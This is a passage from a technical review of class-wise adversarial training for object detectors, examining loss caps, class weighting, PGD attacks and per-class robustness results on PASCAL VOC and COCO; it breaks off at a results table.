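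The background can affect robustness even in a classifier. Tian and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in 1,000 test images of cats with plain white. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.2 to 40.3 percent, while accuracy on clean images rose only from 71.0 to 74.2 percent. Some classes may therefore be less robust partly because of the backgrounds they are photographed against. This experiment covered only one class, though, and a detector has to find objects in whatever surroundings they appear.

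Finally, the boxes of objects in the same image can overlap and share pixels, as when a person on a sofa covers part of it. In *VizWiz-FewShot* (2022), a dataset of photographs taken by people with visual impairments, seven of the ten most common pairs of categories include a person, often with something the person wears or holds. The paper reports an average of 8.87 co-occurrences of categories per image in COCO, compared with 2.29 in its own dataset.

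Within-image imbalance should matter most at pixels that affect the loss for more than one class. Suppose an image contains nine cars and one dog. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so if a pixel affects only the dog's loss, the attacker changes it by a full step even when the dog contributes only a tenth of the total loss. The imbalance matters when changing a pixel raises the loss for one class and lowers it for the other. If brightening a pixel raises the loss on each car box by 1 and lowers the loss on the dog's box by 4, the total rises by 5, so the attacker brightens the pixel and makes the dog easier to detect. If each class has equal weight, the cars' average of +1 no longer outweighs the dog's −4, and the attacker darkens the pixel instead.

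## How class-wise attacks and class-wise adversarial training work

Chen and colleagues change the loss that the training attack maximises in three stages. They first cap the detector's classification loss and its box-regression loss, then apply the cap to each matched default box separately, and finally average the losses class by class so that each class has equal weight. They made each stage a separate training method, so their experiments can separate the effect of the class weights from that of the cap.

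### Capping the two task losses

Chen and colleagues object that MTD's perturbations, each based on the loss for a single task, may not attack both tasks effectively. Their first method, task-oriented adversarial training (TOAT), computes a single perturbation from both losses. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\hat{\ell}_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta)+\hat{\ell}_{\text{reg}}(x+\delta),\qquad \hat{\ell}_{t}=\min(\ell_{t},\beta)$$

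Here $\ell_t$ is the detector's loss on one task for the whole image, and $\beta$ is the cap, which Chen and colleagues usually set to 6. Without the cap, this would be plain adversarial training.

The cap exists because the classification loss, a form of cross-entropy, has no upper limit. An attacker can raise it as much by making a wrong prediction worse as by spoiling a correct one. Lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.25 percent to 0.0025 percent adds 4.6 to the loss, even though the detector had already failed on that object, whereas lowering it from 90 percent to 1 percent adds only 4.5 and makes the detector miss an object it would have found.

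The gradient also favours objects that the attack has already hidden. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $s$ is the raw score from which the network computes it, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{cls}}}{\partial s}=-(1-p)$$

Lowering the score raises the loss at a rate of 0.1 when $p$ is 90 percent and almost 1 when $p$ is 0.25 percent. If changing a pixel moves both scores equally, the hidden object influences the attack about ten times as much as the one the detector still recognises.

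Chen and colleagues took the loss cap from research on universal perturbations, each of which fools a classifier on many images. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, pointed out that an attacker could, in the worst case, drive the average loss to infinity by getting just one image misclassified. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes the same problem as a "winner-takes-all tendency", in which the attack causes very confident mistakes on some images and leaves others correctly classified. Both papers cap the loss to prevent this.

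The objects in a picture share one perturbation, much as separate images share a universal perturbation. The objects probably compete less, because they mostly occupy different pixels, whereas a universal perturbation changes the same pixels in every image.

Once a loss reaches the cap of 6, its gradient is zero, so it no longer influences the attack. For a single box, a cross-entropy of 6 means that the correct class has a probability of $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25 percent. A VOC detector divides the probability among 20 classes and the background, so the correct class cannot rank first once its probability falls below 1 in 21, which corresponds to a loss of 3.0. On COCO, with 80 classes, the corresponding loss is 4.4. The attack may therefore keep increasing a box's loss for some time after the label is wrong.

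### Capping each matched box

A cap on the loss for the whole image can stop the attack too early. Suppose an image has two matched boxes, with classification losses of 12 and 0.5. Their average is 6.25, which exceeds the cap, so the classification gradient is zero for both boxes. But the detector gives the second box's correct class a probability of 61 percent.

Object-wise adversarial training (OWAT), the second method, caps each loss before adding them up:

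$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\min\left(\ell_{\text{cls}}^{(i)},\beta\right)+\min\left(\ell_{\text{reg}}^{(i)},\beta\right)\right)$$

In the example, the first box now contributes a constant 6 and no gradient. The second still has its full gradient, so the attack concentrates on the object it has not yet hidden. If later steps bring the first box's loss back below 6, that box becomes a target again.

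A box's classification and regression losses have separate caps, so the attack can stop trying to change the box's label while it continues to move the box, or the reverse. The regression loss reaches 6 when, for example, each of the four offsets is wrong by 2, because each then adds 1.5 to the loss.

Despite the method's name, the formula counts each matched box separately, so an object with six matched boxes counts six times as much as an object with one. The attack targets all of an object's matched boxes, not only the one that overlaps it most. That makes sense because non-maximum suppression runs only when the detector is in use. If the attack spoiled only the box with the most overlap, another box on the same object could replace it in the output.

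### Giving each class the same weight

Class-wise adversarial training (CWAT) keeps the cap on each box and changes how the losses add up. The class-wise attack (CWA) maximises

$$L'_C=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\left(\hat{\ell}_{\text{cls}}^{(c,j)}+\hat{\ell}_{\text{reg}}^{(c,j)}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes present in the image and $n_c$ is the number of matched boxes for class $c$. The formula first averages the capped losses within each class and then averages the results across classes. Each box of class $c$ therefore has a weight of $1/(C n_c)$.

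Suppose an image has 36 matched boxes on people and 4 on a dog.

| | People | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Matched boxes | 36 | 4 |
| Ordinary loss: weight per box | 1/40 | 1/40 |
| Ordinary loss: weight of the class | 90% | 10% |
| Class-wise loss: weight per box | 1/72 | 1/8 |
| Class-wise loss: weight of the class | 50% | 50% |

In the class-wise loss, one dog box counts as much as nine person boxes. The weight of a dog box rises fivefold, and the weight of a person box falls by a little under half.

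Suppose the attack has lowered the probability of the correct class to 1 percent on every person box, while the dog boxes are still at 90 percent. Using the rates above, the classification loss for people contributes about 89 times as much to the gradient as the loss for the dog when all boxes count equally, and about 10 times as much with equal class weights. Equal class weights do not make the contributions equal, because these also depend on how far the attack on each class has progressed. Once the probability on the person boxes falls below 0.25 percent, the cap removes their classification gradient, and the dog accounts for all that remains. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that each pixel affects the scores of all the boxes equally.

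A class with very few boxes can gain a lot of weight. If the same image also has a bicycle with one matched box, that box receives a third of the total weight, as much as all 36 person boxes together. The formula also does not balance objects within a class. If the four dog boxes belonged to two dogs, three to one and one to the other, the first dog would have three quarters of the weight for dogs.

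When an image contains only one class, every matched box has a weight of $1/n$, as in the ordinary loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant does not change the attack, and the class-wise attack on the matched boxes is the same as the object-wise one. Most VOC images contain a single category, so for them only the cap distinguishes CWAT from plain adversarial training.

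Nor does the formula correct dataset-level imbalance, since it does not change how often the detector trains on each class.

The formula leaves out the background boxes. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues say the attack also uses a percentage of the unmatched boxes, as ordinary SSD training does. Raising the loss on these boxes can make the detector report objects that are not there. The example could have up to 120 background boxes, at most three for every matched box, but the paper does not give their weight relative to the matched boxes. The shares in the table therefore cover only the matched boxes.

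### The training algorithm

Training with a strong attack is slow because each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network to compute the gradient. Training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reduced this by computing the gradients for the model's parameters and for the image in the same backward pass, so that each pass improves both the model and the attack. Their method trains on the same small batch of images $m$ times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$ to keep the total amount of training the same.

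On CIFAR-10, free adversarial training with each minibatch replayed eight times ($m=8$) took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training, while seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes. The free method was also slightly more accurate under a 20-step attack, at 46.8 percent versus 45.8 percent.

Chen and colleagues adapted this method for detectors and set $m=4$. Their published algorithm works as follows:

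1. The training program takes a batch of images and adds the current perturbation $\delta$.
2. It computes the gradient of the class-wise loss $L'_C$ with respect to $\delta$.
3. It computes the gradient of the ordinary detection loss $L$ with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ on the same perturbed images, then updates the model.
4. It changes $\delta$ by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of the gradient from step 2, and brings any value outside the budget back to the limit.
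5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on the same images until it has done them four times, then moves to the next batch.

The algorithm updates the model before it updates the perturbation, which makes the attack weaker than "four steps" might suggest. It does not reset $\delta$ between batches, so the first model update on a new batch uses a perturbation left over from different images. The next three use perturbations that have had one, two and three steps on the current images, and the result of the fourth step carries over to the next batch. Each step is also as large as the whole budget, so the perturbation can take few different values.

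The algorithm averages the perturbation's gradient over all the images in the batch. Taken literally, this would produce one perturbation for the whole batch, as in *Universal Adversarial Training*, and classes in different images would also compete with one another. But Chen and colleagues describe their perturbation as being for "a given image", so the average is probably loose notation for a separate perturbation on each image. Li and colleagues write their algorithm with the same average.

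Li and colleagues tested whether reusing batches weakens a detector's defence. They trained Faster R-CNN from a backbone (the network that extracts image features) already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The attack used the ordinary detection loss, without class weights. The table gives mAP on VOC.

| Training method | Clean | A_cls | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse, $m=2$ | 75.7 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
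| Reuse, $m=4$ | 69.7 | 32.2 | 34.4 |
| Reuse, $m=6$ | 64.7 | 31.1 | 33.8 |
| Ten-step PGD | 68.9 | 32.4 | 34.6 |

Repeating each batch four times ($m=4$) nearly matched ten-step PGD with about a tenth of the computation. More repeats lowered accuracy on clean images without making the detector more robust. Chen and colleagues' choice of four therefore looks reasonable, although their SSD started from an ordinarily trained model and might behave differently.

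### Which loss trains the model

The published algorithm uses the class-wise loss only to find the perturbation. It updates the model with the ordinary loss, which has no caps or class weights. In the example with 36 person boxes and 4 dog boxes, the dog class has half the weight in the attack but only a tenth of the matched-box terms in the loss used to update the model.

This differs from the paper's formulas for TOAT and OWAT, which use the same capped loss in both the minimisation and the maximisation. The text is ambiguous about CWAT because it attributes the method's benefits to "adversarial training based on the proposed class weighted loss", which could mean that the loss is used only in the attack or also in the model update.

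Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) report in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* that no original code is available to settle the question. They wrote their own version of CWAT for comparison. Their instructions run MTD and CWAT with the same training program and configuration file and change only the type of attack, which suggests that the class weights in their version affect only the attack. They also describe CWAT as making the attack as consistent as possible across classes and then training on the resulting images. Li and colleagues likewise present it as a way of generating training examples, but the ready-made configurations in their public code do not include CWAT, so they cannot be used to check this. Both teams' descriptions agree with the algorithm as printed, which makes that reading more likely.

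The cap is useful in the attack, but there is good reason to leave it out of the model update. Under the cap, a box with a loss above 6 has no gradient, so the attack can shift to other objects. In the update, the model would learn nothing from its worst mistakes. For example, if the attack lowered the predicted probability of the correct class to 0.1 percent for every dog box, each box would have a loss of 6.9, and a capped update would give the model no signal to recognise the dog again.

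This reason does not apply to the class weights. Developers could leave out the cap and still give the people and the dog equal weight in the update. This would differ from the published algorithm, because it would change what the model learns from an image as well as how the attack alters the image. It could also change accuracy on clean images, since the detector would learn more from each dog box and less from each person box.

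Using two losses also weakens the min-max logic of adversarial training, because the attack no longer maximises the loss that training reduces. The class-wise attack may choose a perturbation that harms detection of the dog more but raises the ordinary loss less. A low training loss is then a less reliable guide to how high an attacker could push that loss, even if the class-wise attack perfectly maximises its own.

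### Computational cost

Using different losses for the attack and the update reduces the computational saving that Shafahi and colleagues achieved. One forward pass can produce both losses, but each needs its own backward pass, so Chen and colleagues count two backward passes per training step.

They count 23 for MTD: ten for the attack on each of the two tasks, two for choosing between the perturbed images, and one for updating the model. The two for choosing seem unnecessary, because comparing losses does not require a gradient. A larger reservation is that they assume ten-step attacks. Zhang and Wang proposed MTD with one step per task, which would need five, counted the same way.

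In practice, CWAT trained 3.19 times faster than MTD on four GPUs with 14 images on each. This speedup is much smaller than the ratio of 23 to 2, presumably because forward passes, image loading and other work also take time. It comes from reusing batches and has little to do with the class weights, which only multiply losses the detector has already computed. Chen and colleagues also applied batch reuse to MTD and called the result MTD-fast.

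The 3.19 figure may not describe the detectors in the paper's main results. The paper introduces the fast algorithm as the final version of the method, but also says the authors chose ten-step PGD to generate the training examples. It does not state which procedure produced the reported CWAT detector.

### The argument for more even robustness

Chen and colleagues' case for equal class weights can be set out in five steps:

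1. The class with the most matched boxes in an image dominates the ordinary training attack.
2. That attack therefore perturbs the image only weakly with respect to the other classes.
3. Training on weak attacks against a class leaves the detector with weak robustness on that class.
4. Equal class weights make the attack equally strong against every class in the image.
5. Training on this more even attack therefore makes robustness more even across classes.

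In a crowded image, the first step follows from arithmetic, at least for the weights. For the second step, Chen and colleagues show examples in which an attack on the ordinary loss leaves some objects correctly detected, even with 20 attack steps and a perturbation budget of 16. The class-wise attack affects objects in the same images more evenly. These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. They also do not separate the effect of the class weights from that of the cap, since the class-wise attack uses both.

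The second step holds only at pixels where the classes' gradients conflict, as in the earlier example of nine cars and a dog. Let $g_P$ and $g_D$ be the average effects of brightening a pixel on the loss for a person box and for a dog box. In the example with 36 person boxes and 4 dog boxes, the two attacks change the pixel in these directions:

$$\text{ordinary: }\;\text{sign}(0.9\,g_P+0.1\,g_D)\qquad\text{class-wise: }\;\text{sign}(0.5\,g_P+0.5\,g_D)$$

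Where the signs of $g_P$ and $g_D$ differ, the class-wise attack favours the dog whenever $g_D$ is larger in magnitude than $g_P$, but the ordinary attack does so only when $g_D$ is more than nine times as large. The weights therefore matter only where the signs differ and the magnitude of $g_D$ is between one and nine times that of $g_P$.

If the two gradients were independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, this would be true of about 21 percent of pixels. The real share is probably lower when the objects are far apart, because each pixel would mostly affect the nearest object. It could be higher when objects overlap and the gradients often conflict. These estimates are inferred from the update rule and ignore the cap, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the gradients conflict. Where the class-wise attack does change direction, it trades some harm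 to the people for more harm to the dog.

There is good evidence for the third step in whole models. Shafahi and colleagues note that training on one-step attacks gives robustness against them but not against PGD. It is less clear that the same applies to one class within a detector, because the classes share most of the network. Features made more robust by training on attacks on people might also help the detector recognise a dog.

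Giving two classes equal weight in the loss does not necessarily make the attack equally strong on both, although the fourth step assumes it does. The same perturbation budget may be enough to hide a cow but not a car, for instance if cows are easier to mistake for another class. Attacking both classes equally may even be undesirable, because a class that is easy to fool might need a different kind of training from one that is hard to fool.

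The conclusion also depends on what the model learns from the attacked images. In the published algorithm, a more damaging perturbation raises the dog's loss, which gives the model more to correct, but a dog box still has no more weight in the update than a person box. Difficult classes and classes with few training images would remain at a disadvantage even if the attack were perfectly balanced. Per-class results on VOC and COCO therefore test the argument better than the balance of the attack does.

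## Per-class robustness on PASCAL VOC and COCO

Chen and colleagues published the robust AP of all 20 VOC classes, so readers can check whether class-wise training protects the classes more evenly. They attacked three SSDs on the VOC 2007 test images: one undefended, one with object-wise adversarial training and one with class-wise adversarial training. Both training methods cap the loss of each box in the attack, so they differ mainly in the class weights. The team ran three attacks on each detector, all using PGD with ten steps and a budget of 8: object-wise, class-wise and a version of MTD's training attack (the MTD attack).

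### Strong and weak classes on VOC

The table gives AP under the class-wise attack for 12 of the 20 classes.

| Class | Training objects | Undefended | Object-wise training | Class-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3,267 | 9.2 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| Aeroplane | 1,171 | 0.2 | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| Bicycle | 1,064 | 0.1 | 35.7 | 33.8 |
| Person | 13,256 | 1.6 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| Bus | 822 | 0.1 | 27.8 | 26.6 |
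| TV or monitor | 1,108 | 0.2 | 24.1 | 23.5 |
| Sheep | 1,070 | 0.1 | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| Chair | 3,152 | 0.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Potted plant | 1,487 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Dog | 2,025 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Cat | 1,593 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Cow | 847 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| mAP, all 20 classes | | 0.6 | 20.3 | 19.9 |

Class-wise training raised AP for every class, but by very different amounts. Compared with the undefended detector, AP rose by 35.1 points for aeroplanes and 3.3 for cows.

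Class frequency does not explain the differences in robust AP. Chairs are almost three times as common as aeroplanes in the training images, but their robust AP is less than a third as high. Across all 20 classes, the rank correlation between the number of training objects and robust AP is −0.08 for the class-wise trained detector. (Rank correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and is about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With 20 classes, anything between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily be chance.) The correlation between robust AP and the number of objects per image is also −0.08, so classes that appear in groups are no better protected than those that appear singly.

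The kind of object matters more. With class-wise training, the seven vehicle classes average 28.9 AP under the class-wise attack, against 14.8 for the six household classes and 12.6 for the six animal classes. Boats, at 11.6, and horses, at 28.4, are exceptions. The pattern resembles the results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, in which cars were the most robust class and cats the least. Object-wise training gives nearly the same averages, with 29.8 for vehicles, 15.0 for household objects and 12.8 for animals.

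Much of the cat class's low robustness on CIFAR-10 came from its similarity to dogs. Similarity between classes may matter less in detectors. When Li and colleagues sorted the errors of three adversarially trained detectors on COCO, they found that attacks mainly made the detectors miss objects or report objects where there was only background. Confusion between similar classes was a smaller problem. The cow class may therefore have a low AP because the detector misses cows rather than because it mistakes them for horses. Per-class error counts would show which is true for VOC, but Chen and colleagues give only the APs.

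Chen and colleagues also don't report each class's clean AP, so we can't calculate how much of its accuracy each class retained. As a rough comparison, the original SSD of Liu and colleagues had a clean AP of 86.1 for cats and 47.6 for bottles, while Chen and colleagues' class-wise trained detector scored 8.7 for cats and 10.0 for bottles under attack. Cats seem to go from one of the easier classes to one of the weakest. But adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, perhaps by much more for cats than for bottles, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

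### Why a score of 9 may mean almost nothing

Some of the low scores may overstate how well the detector works. The VOC 2007 metric calculates average precision (AP) as the mean of the precision at eleven levels of recall, starting at zero. The precision at each level is the highest that the detector reaches at that recall or above. If the detector's most confident detection for a class is correct, precision at zero recall is 1. A detector could therefore score 1/11, or 9.1%, for dogs by finding only one dog in the whole test set, as long as that was its most confident dog detection.

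Chen and colleagues appear to have used this rule. Across the three attacks on the undefended detector, 57 of the 60 class scores are 3.7 or lower. The other three are very close to 1/11, or 9.1%: 9.2 for bicycles and 9.1 for potted plants under the object-wise attack, and 9.2 for cars under the class-wise attack.

The exceptions seem more likely to come from a few lucky detections at the top of the ranking than from object size, as Chen and colleagues suggest. They propose that the attacks fail on classes such as bicycles and cars because these usually appear as large objects, which SSD handles differently. But trains, buses and sofas are often large too, and the same two attacks reduced all of them to 1.1 or less. Chen and colleagues also don't mention potted plants, which are not especially large.

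The same effect may be hiding failures in the trained detectors. Under the class-wise attack, the class-wise trained detector scores between 8.7 and 11.1 on six classes: birds, bottles, cats, chairs, dogs and potted plants. Across both trained detectors and all three attacks, scores barely change for bottles (9.9 to 10.2) and potted plants (9.4 to 9.9). The detectors may find very few of these objects but be right about their most confident detections, or they may find many with low precision. AP alone cannot distinguish the two.

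If the first explanation is right, measuring the full area under the curve would give these classes scores near zero, and the spread between classes would be larger than the published figures suggest. The score for cows would also depend on very few detections. For example, if the most confident detection is wrong and the next is correct, precision is 0.5, which contributes 4.5 to AP instead of 9.1. Differences of a few points between the two trained detectors on cows are therefore weak evidence about how many cows either one finds.

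### Does class-wise training even out the classes?

Chen and colleagues say that class-wise training improves robustness "effectively and evenly" for all classes compared with previous defences. Their per-class results do not include a previous defence, so the closest available comparison is between their own two methods, object-wise and class-wise training. In the table, each arrow runs from the object-wise result to the class-wise result.

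| Attack | Spread | Worst-class AP | Best-to-worst gap | Mean of the five weakest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTD attack | 11.5 → 10.2 | 5.4 → 8.9 | 35.5 → 32.2 | 8.6 → 10.0 |
| Object-wise attack | 11.7 → 10.7 | 5.0 → 6.9 | 37.3 → 36.0 | 8.5 → 9.7 |
| Class-wise attack | 10.8 → 10.8 | 5.8 → 3.3 | 36.7 → 40.2 | 8.5 → 8.1 |

Class-wise training makes robustness slightly more even across classes under the MTD and object-wise attacks, but not under the class-wise attack. This is surprising because adversarial training usually protects best against the attack used in training.

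Under the MTD attack, the spread fell partly because weak classes improved and partly because strong ones got worse. AP rose by 3.6 points for dogs, 3.5 for cows, 2.9 for sheep and 1.4 for chairs. It fell by 6.4 for trains, 3.3 for horses and 2.9 each for aeroplanes and dining tables. Over all 20 classes, the losses total 23.2 points and the gains 12.7.

This levelling is probably more than noise. The correlation between the change in a class's AP and its average AP across the two detectors is −0.56. Chance would produce a correlation this strong only about one time in a hundred if errors were independent across classes, but they probably aren't, since all 20 classes share a network. Chen and colleagues also report only one detector for each method. If retraining the same detector typically changes each class's AP by about 1.7 points, that would be enough to produce changes as large as theirs,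 though not necessarily the tendency for strong classes to lose AP and weak ones to gain it.

A stricter test scores each class by its lowest AP across the three attacks, since a real attacker could choose whichever works best on that class. On this test, class-wise training barely changes the spread (10.5, against 10.8 with object-wise training) and lowers the AP of the worst class, cows, from 5.0 to 3.3. If cows are excluded, the lowest AP rises from 7.1 (dogs) to 8.7 (cats), so the worst-class result depends heavily on the AP for cows, which is uncertain.

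The ranking of classes barely changes either. Under the class-wise attack, the rank correlation between the two detectors' scores is 0.99. With both methods, the four strongest classes are cars, aeroplanes, bicycles and people, in that order, and the weakest is cows.

Without per-class results for plain adversarial training, it is unclear whether capping each box's loss, without class weights, makes robustness more even across classes. With or without the weights, robustness could be more or less even than under plain training.

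Another reason for caution is that the attacks may have been weak. Li and colleagues point out that earlier studies of robust detectors used PGD steps as large as the whole budget. Smaller steps would probably lower many of the class scores, and there is no reason to expect equal drops across classes. Li and colleagues re-tested class-wise training with smaller steps but report only averages across classes.

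### Does the class-wise attack reach outnumbered classes?

The case for class-wise training assumes that ordinary attacks neglect classes with few matched boxes. Results on the undefended detector offer little support for this. The MTD attack, which has no class weights, reduced every class to an AP of 3.7 or lower, with cats and cows at zero and sofas at 0.1. The class-wise attack lowered mAP a little further, from 1.1 to 0.6, but very little AP was left to remove.

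Under the class-wise attack, only cars (9.2) and people (1.6), the two most common classes in the training set, scored above 0.2. An attack that gives common classes less weight might well miss a few more of their objects. These scores are weak evidence of that, though, because the score for cars may come from a single confident detection and people scored higher under the MTD attack (3.5).

An undefended detector is a poor test, however, because almost any strong attack ruins its accuracy. The choice of target may matter more during adversarial training, when the model is already partly robust. Comparing the object-wise and class-wise attacks on the same trained detector is more informative, because they differ mainly in their class weights.

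On the object-wise trained detector, the class-wise attack hurt some classes much more than the object-wise attack did. The table lists the eight classes with the largest differences. The last column gives their AP under the class-wise attack after class-wise training.

| Class | Objects per image | Object-wise attack | Class-wise attack | Class-wise attack after class-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
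| Dining table | 1.1 | 31.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Horse | 1.4 | 37.3 | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| Cat | 1.1 | 16.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Train | 1.1 | 32.1 | 25.9 | 24.8 |
| Motorbike | 1.4 | 32.8 | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| Boat | 1.7 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| Sofa | 1.1 | 17.4 | 13.4 | 14.2 |
| Bus | 1.4 | 31.6 | 27.8 | 26.6 |

Most of these classes usually appear singly. The class-wise attack did slightly less damage than the object-wise attack to cars, chairs, cows and sheep, which often appear in groups. Across all 20 classes, the rank correlation between the number of objects per image and the change in AP is 0.71, whether the change is measured in points or as a percentage, so the correlation is not only due to weak classes having fewer points to lose. On the class-wise trained detector, the correlation is 0.51.

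Similarly, changing from the MTD attack to the class-wise attack lowers the object-wise trained detector's AP from 31.7 to 22.0 for dining tables and from 36.9 to 27.7 for horses, but raises it slightly for cars and chairs. Dining tables tend to appear with several chairs or people, so one would expect this pattern if class weights redirect the attack towards outnumbered classes.

Co-occurrence does not explain every case. Cats lost 38 percent of their AP when the attack changed from object-wise to class-wise, although the class weights have no effect on the many images that contain only one category. The two attacks may weight the background boxes differently. The number of objects per image is also only a rough proxy for the number of matched boxes.

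These results are still good evidence that the class-wise attack works as intended. However, training on this attack did not protect the classes it targets, which weakens the argument. Under the class-wise attack, six of the eight classes in the table had a lower AP after class-wise training than after object-wise training. The eight classes lost 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.2 for the other twelve. Under the MTD attack, the same eight classes lost 2.0 points on average, while the other twelve gained 0.4.

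Cars gained 1.0 points and people gained 0.5 under the class-wise attack, which gives both classes less weight. These gains are too small to show that training favours common classes, but they are the opposite of what the method should produce.

One possible reason is that the published algorithm uses the class weights in the attack but not in the model update. Training with the weights in both would test this explanation.

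### Evidence by class on COCO

COCO should be a better test of class-wise training because its images contain more categories. However, no published results appear to list robust AP by class for adversarially trained detectors on COCO. Chen and colleagues report only averages for COCO. Their class-wise trained detector had an mAP of 9.2 under the class-wise attack, so at most half of the 80 classes can have scored above 18.4. The average does not show which classes scored higher or whether the weak ones improved.

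More recent evaluations also lack per-class results. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares many detectors on COCO under attacks with a budget of 8, but summarises each one by its mAP. Winter and colleagues introduce two measures to separate how well a detector finds objects from how well it names them. The first merges all classes into one, and the second is the share of all objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. Because the second measure counts every object equally, it can hide a failure in a rare class even more easily than mAP does.

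*PBCAT* (2025) reports results for a single class, testing detectors trained on COCO against attacks on pedestrians in the Inria dataset. These attacks place a visible pattern in the scene instead of changing every pixel slightly. Under one of them, a detector trained with the paper's method had an AP of 58.0, which was 28.1 points higher than that of a detector trained on ordinary small perturbations. This shows how much protection for people can depend on the type of attack, but it doesn't compare people with other classes.

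The most detailed class-level study on COCO tests an undefended Faster R-CNN. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021) compares five categories that matter for driving. For each category, Teli and Oh computed one perturbation to hide its objects across many images. They used only images in which the detector had found at least one object of the category before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

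As the allowed perturbation grew, people were the hardest to hide from the detector, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. This is nearly their order from most to least common in the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The order changed when the perturbation was instead computed over more passes through the images. People still came first, but stop signs rose to second when measured by the share of images with at least one surviving detection, and the correlation with frequency was only 0.3. With only five categories, neither correlation is strong evidence.

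Their measures also favour objects that appear in groups. One is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object of the category. To succeed on this measure, an attack must hide all ten people in a crowd of ten, but usually only one stop sign. The other is the average number of detections per image, not divided by the number before the attack. A category with many objects per image can therefore look resilient even if the attack hides the same proportion of its objects as in other categories. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) also reports the success of universal perturbations for each of six road categories, but to compare attacks.

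Limited evidence also suggests that people are hard to hide from newer detectors. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that learns which parts of an image to perturb most. With ten steps and a perturbation budget of about 8, it reduced the detector DETR's COCO score from 42.1 to 4.1. Its most common failure was not disrupting the main subject of the image, such as a person. In examples from three other detectors, a person and a baseball bat were both still detected.

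These are observations from example images, and none of the detectors had adversarial training. Because people are common in COCO, they would often appear among the failed attacks even if they were no more resistant than other classes. The examples also suggest a cause unrelated to class. In one failed attack, the perturbation concentrated on a distant person instead of the main subject, and in another it largely missed a fire hydrant.

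### Evidence by object size on COCO

The best evidence of uneven protection in adversarially trained COCO detectors comes from comparing objects of different sizes. Li and colleagues report AP, COCO's standard average over several overlap thresholds, separately for small, medium and large objects. The table shows their results for three detectors on clean images and under A_cls with a budget of 4, with the retained share in brackets. FCOS predicts objects without default boxes, and DN-DETR uses a transformer. All three detectors have a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet.

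| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15.0 → 5.6 (37%) | 32.4 → 14.9 (46%) | 40.7 → 22.2 (55%) |
| FCOS | 16.4 → 6.4 (39%) | 33.2 → 16.0 (48%) | 40.8 → 22.4 (55%) |
| DN-DETR | 12.5 → 5.3 (42%) | 34.1 → 17.7 (52%) | 49.6 → 26.7 (54%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness on objects of each size depends on clean accuracy. The ranking by size fits this conclusion, since small objects have the lowest AP both before and after the attack. Small objects also lose the fewest AP points (9.4 for Faster R-CNN, compared with 18.5 for large objects), but they lose a larger share of their AP, so their low clean accuracy does not fully explain their low robust AP.

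The gap between small and large objects depends on the attack. When the attacker raised only the box-regression loss of Faster R-CNN, small objects kept 65 percent of their AP and large ones 68 percent. Small objects therefore seem particularly vulnerable to attacks on the class labels, at least in this detector. In DN-DETR, small objects also lost a larger share of their AP under the box attack, keeping 66 percent compared with 84 percent for large objects.

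Better defences raised AP for objects of every size but widened the gap between sizes. The table shows AP under A_cls for three adversarially trained versions of Faster R-CNN. ConvNeXt-T is a newer backbone about as large as ResNet-50.

| Backbone | Small | Large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary pre-training | 4.1 | 15.5 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial pre-training | 5.6 | 22.2 | 16.6 |
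| ConvNeXt-T, adversarial pre-training | 7.4 | 28.7 | 21.3 |

The strongest version's AP was 80 percent higher than the weakest's for small objects and 85 percent higher for large ones. These relative gains were similar, but small objects fell further behind in AP points. Li and colleagues suggest adversarial training designed specifically for small objects as a next step.

Object size probably contributes to the differences between classes, since some categories nearly always appear small, but it cannot explain every difference. Cats and dogs often fill much of a VOC photograph, yet their AP under the class-wise attack is no higher than that of bottles.

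## Whether class-wise training beats ordinary adversarial training on average

Class-wise training could make a detector more robust on average even if it does little to narrow the gaps between classes. In results from 2021, it appeared to do so on COCO but not on VOC. A later comparison on VOC found almost no difference between class-wise and plain adversarial training.

### The 2021 results

The table gives the mAP of each of Chen and colleagues' SSDs under ten-step PGD with a budget of 8. "Joint loss, no cap" is their closest method to plain adversarial training, and MTD-fast is their version of MTD with batch reuse. The last three methods add a cap on each task's loss, then a cap on each box's losses, then class weights.

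| Dataset | Training | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | None | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
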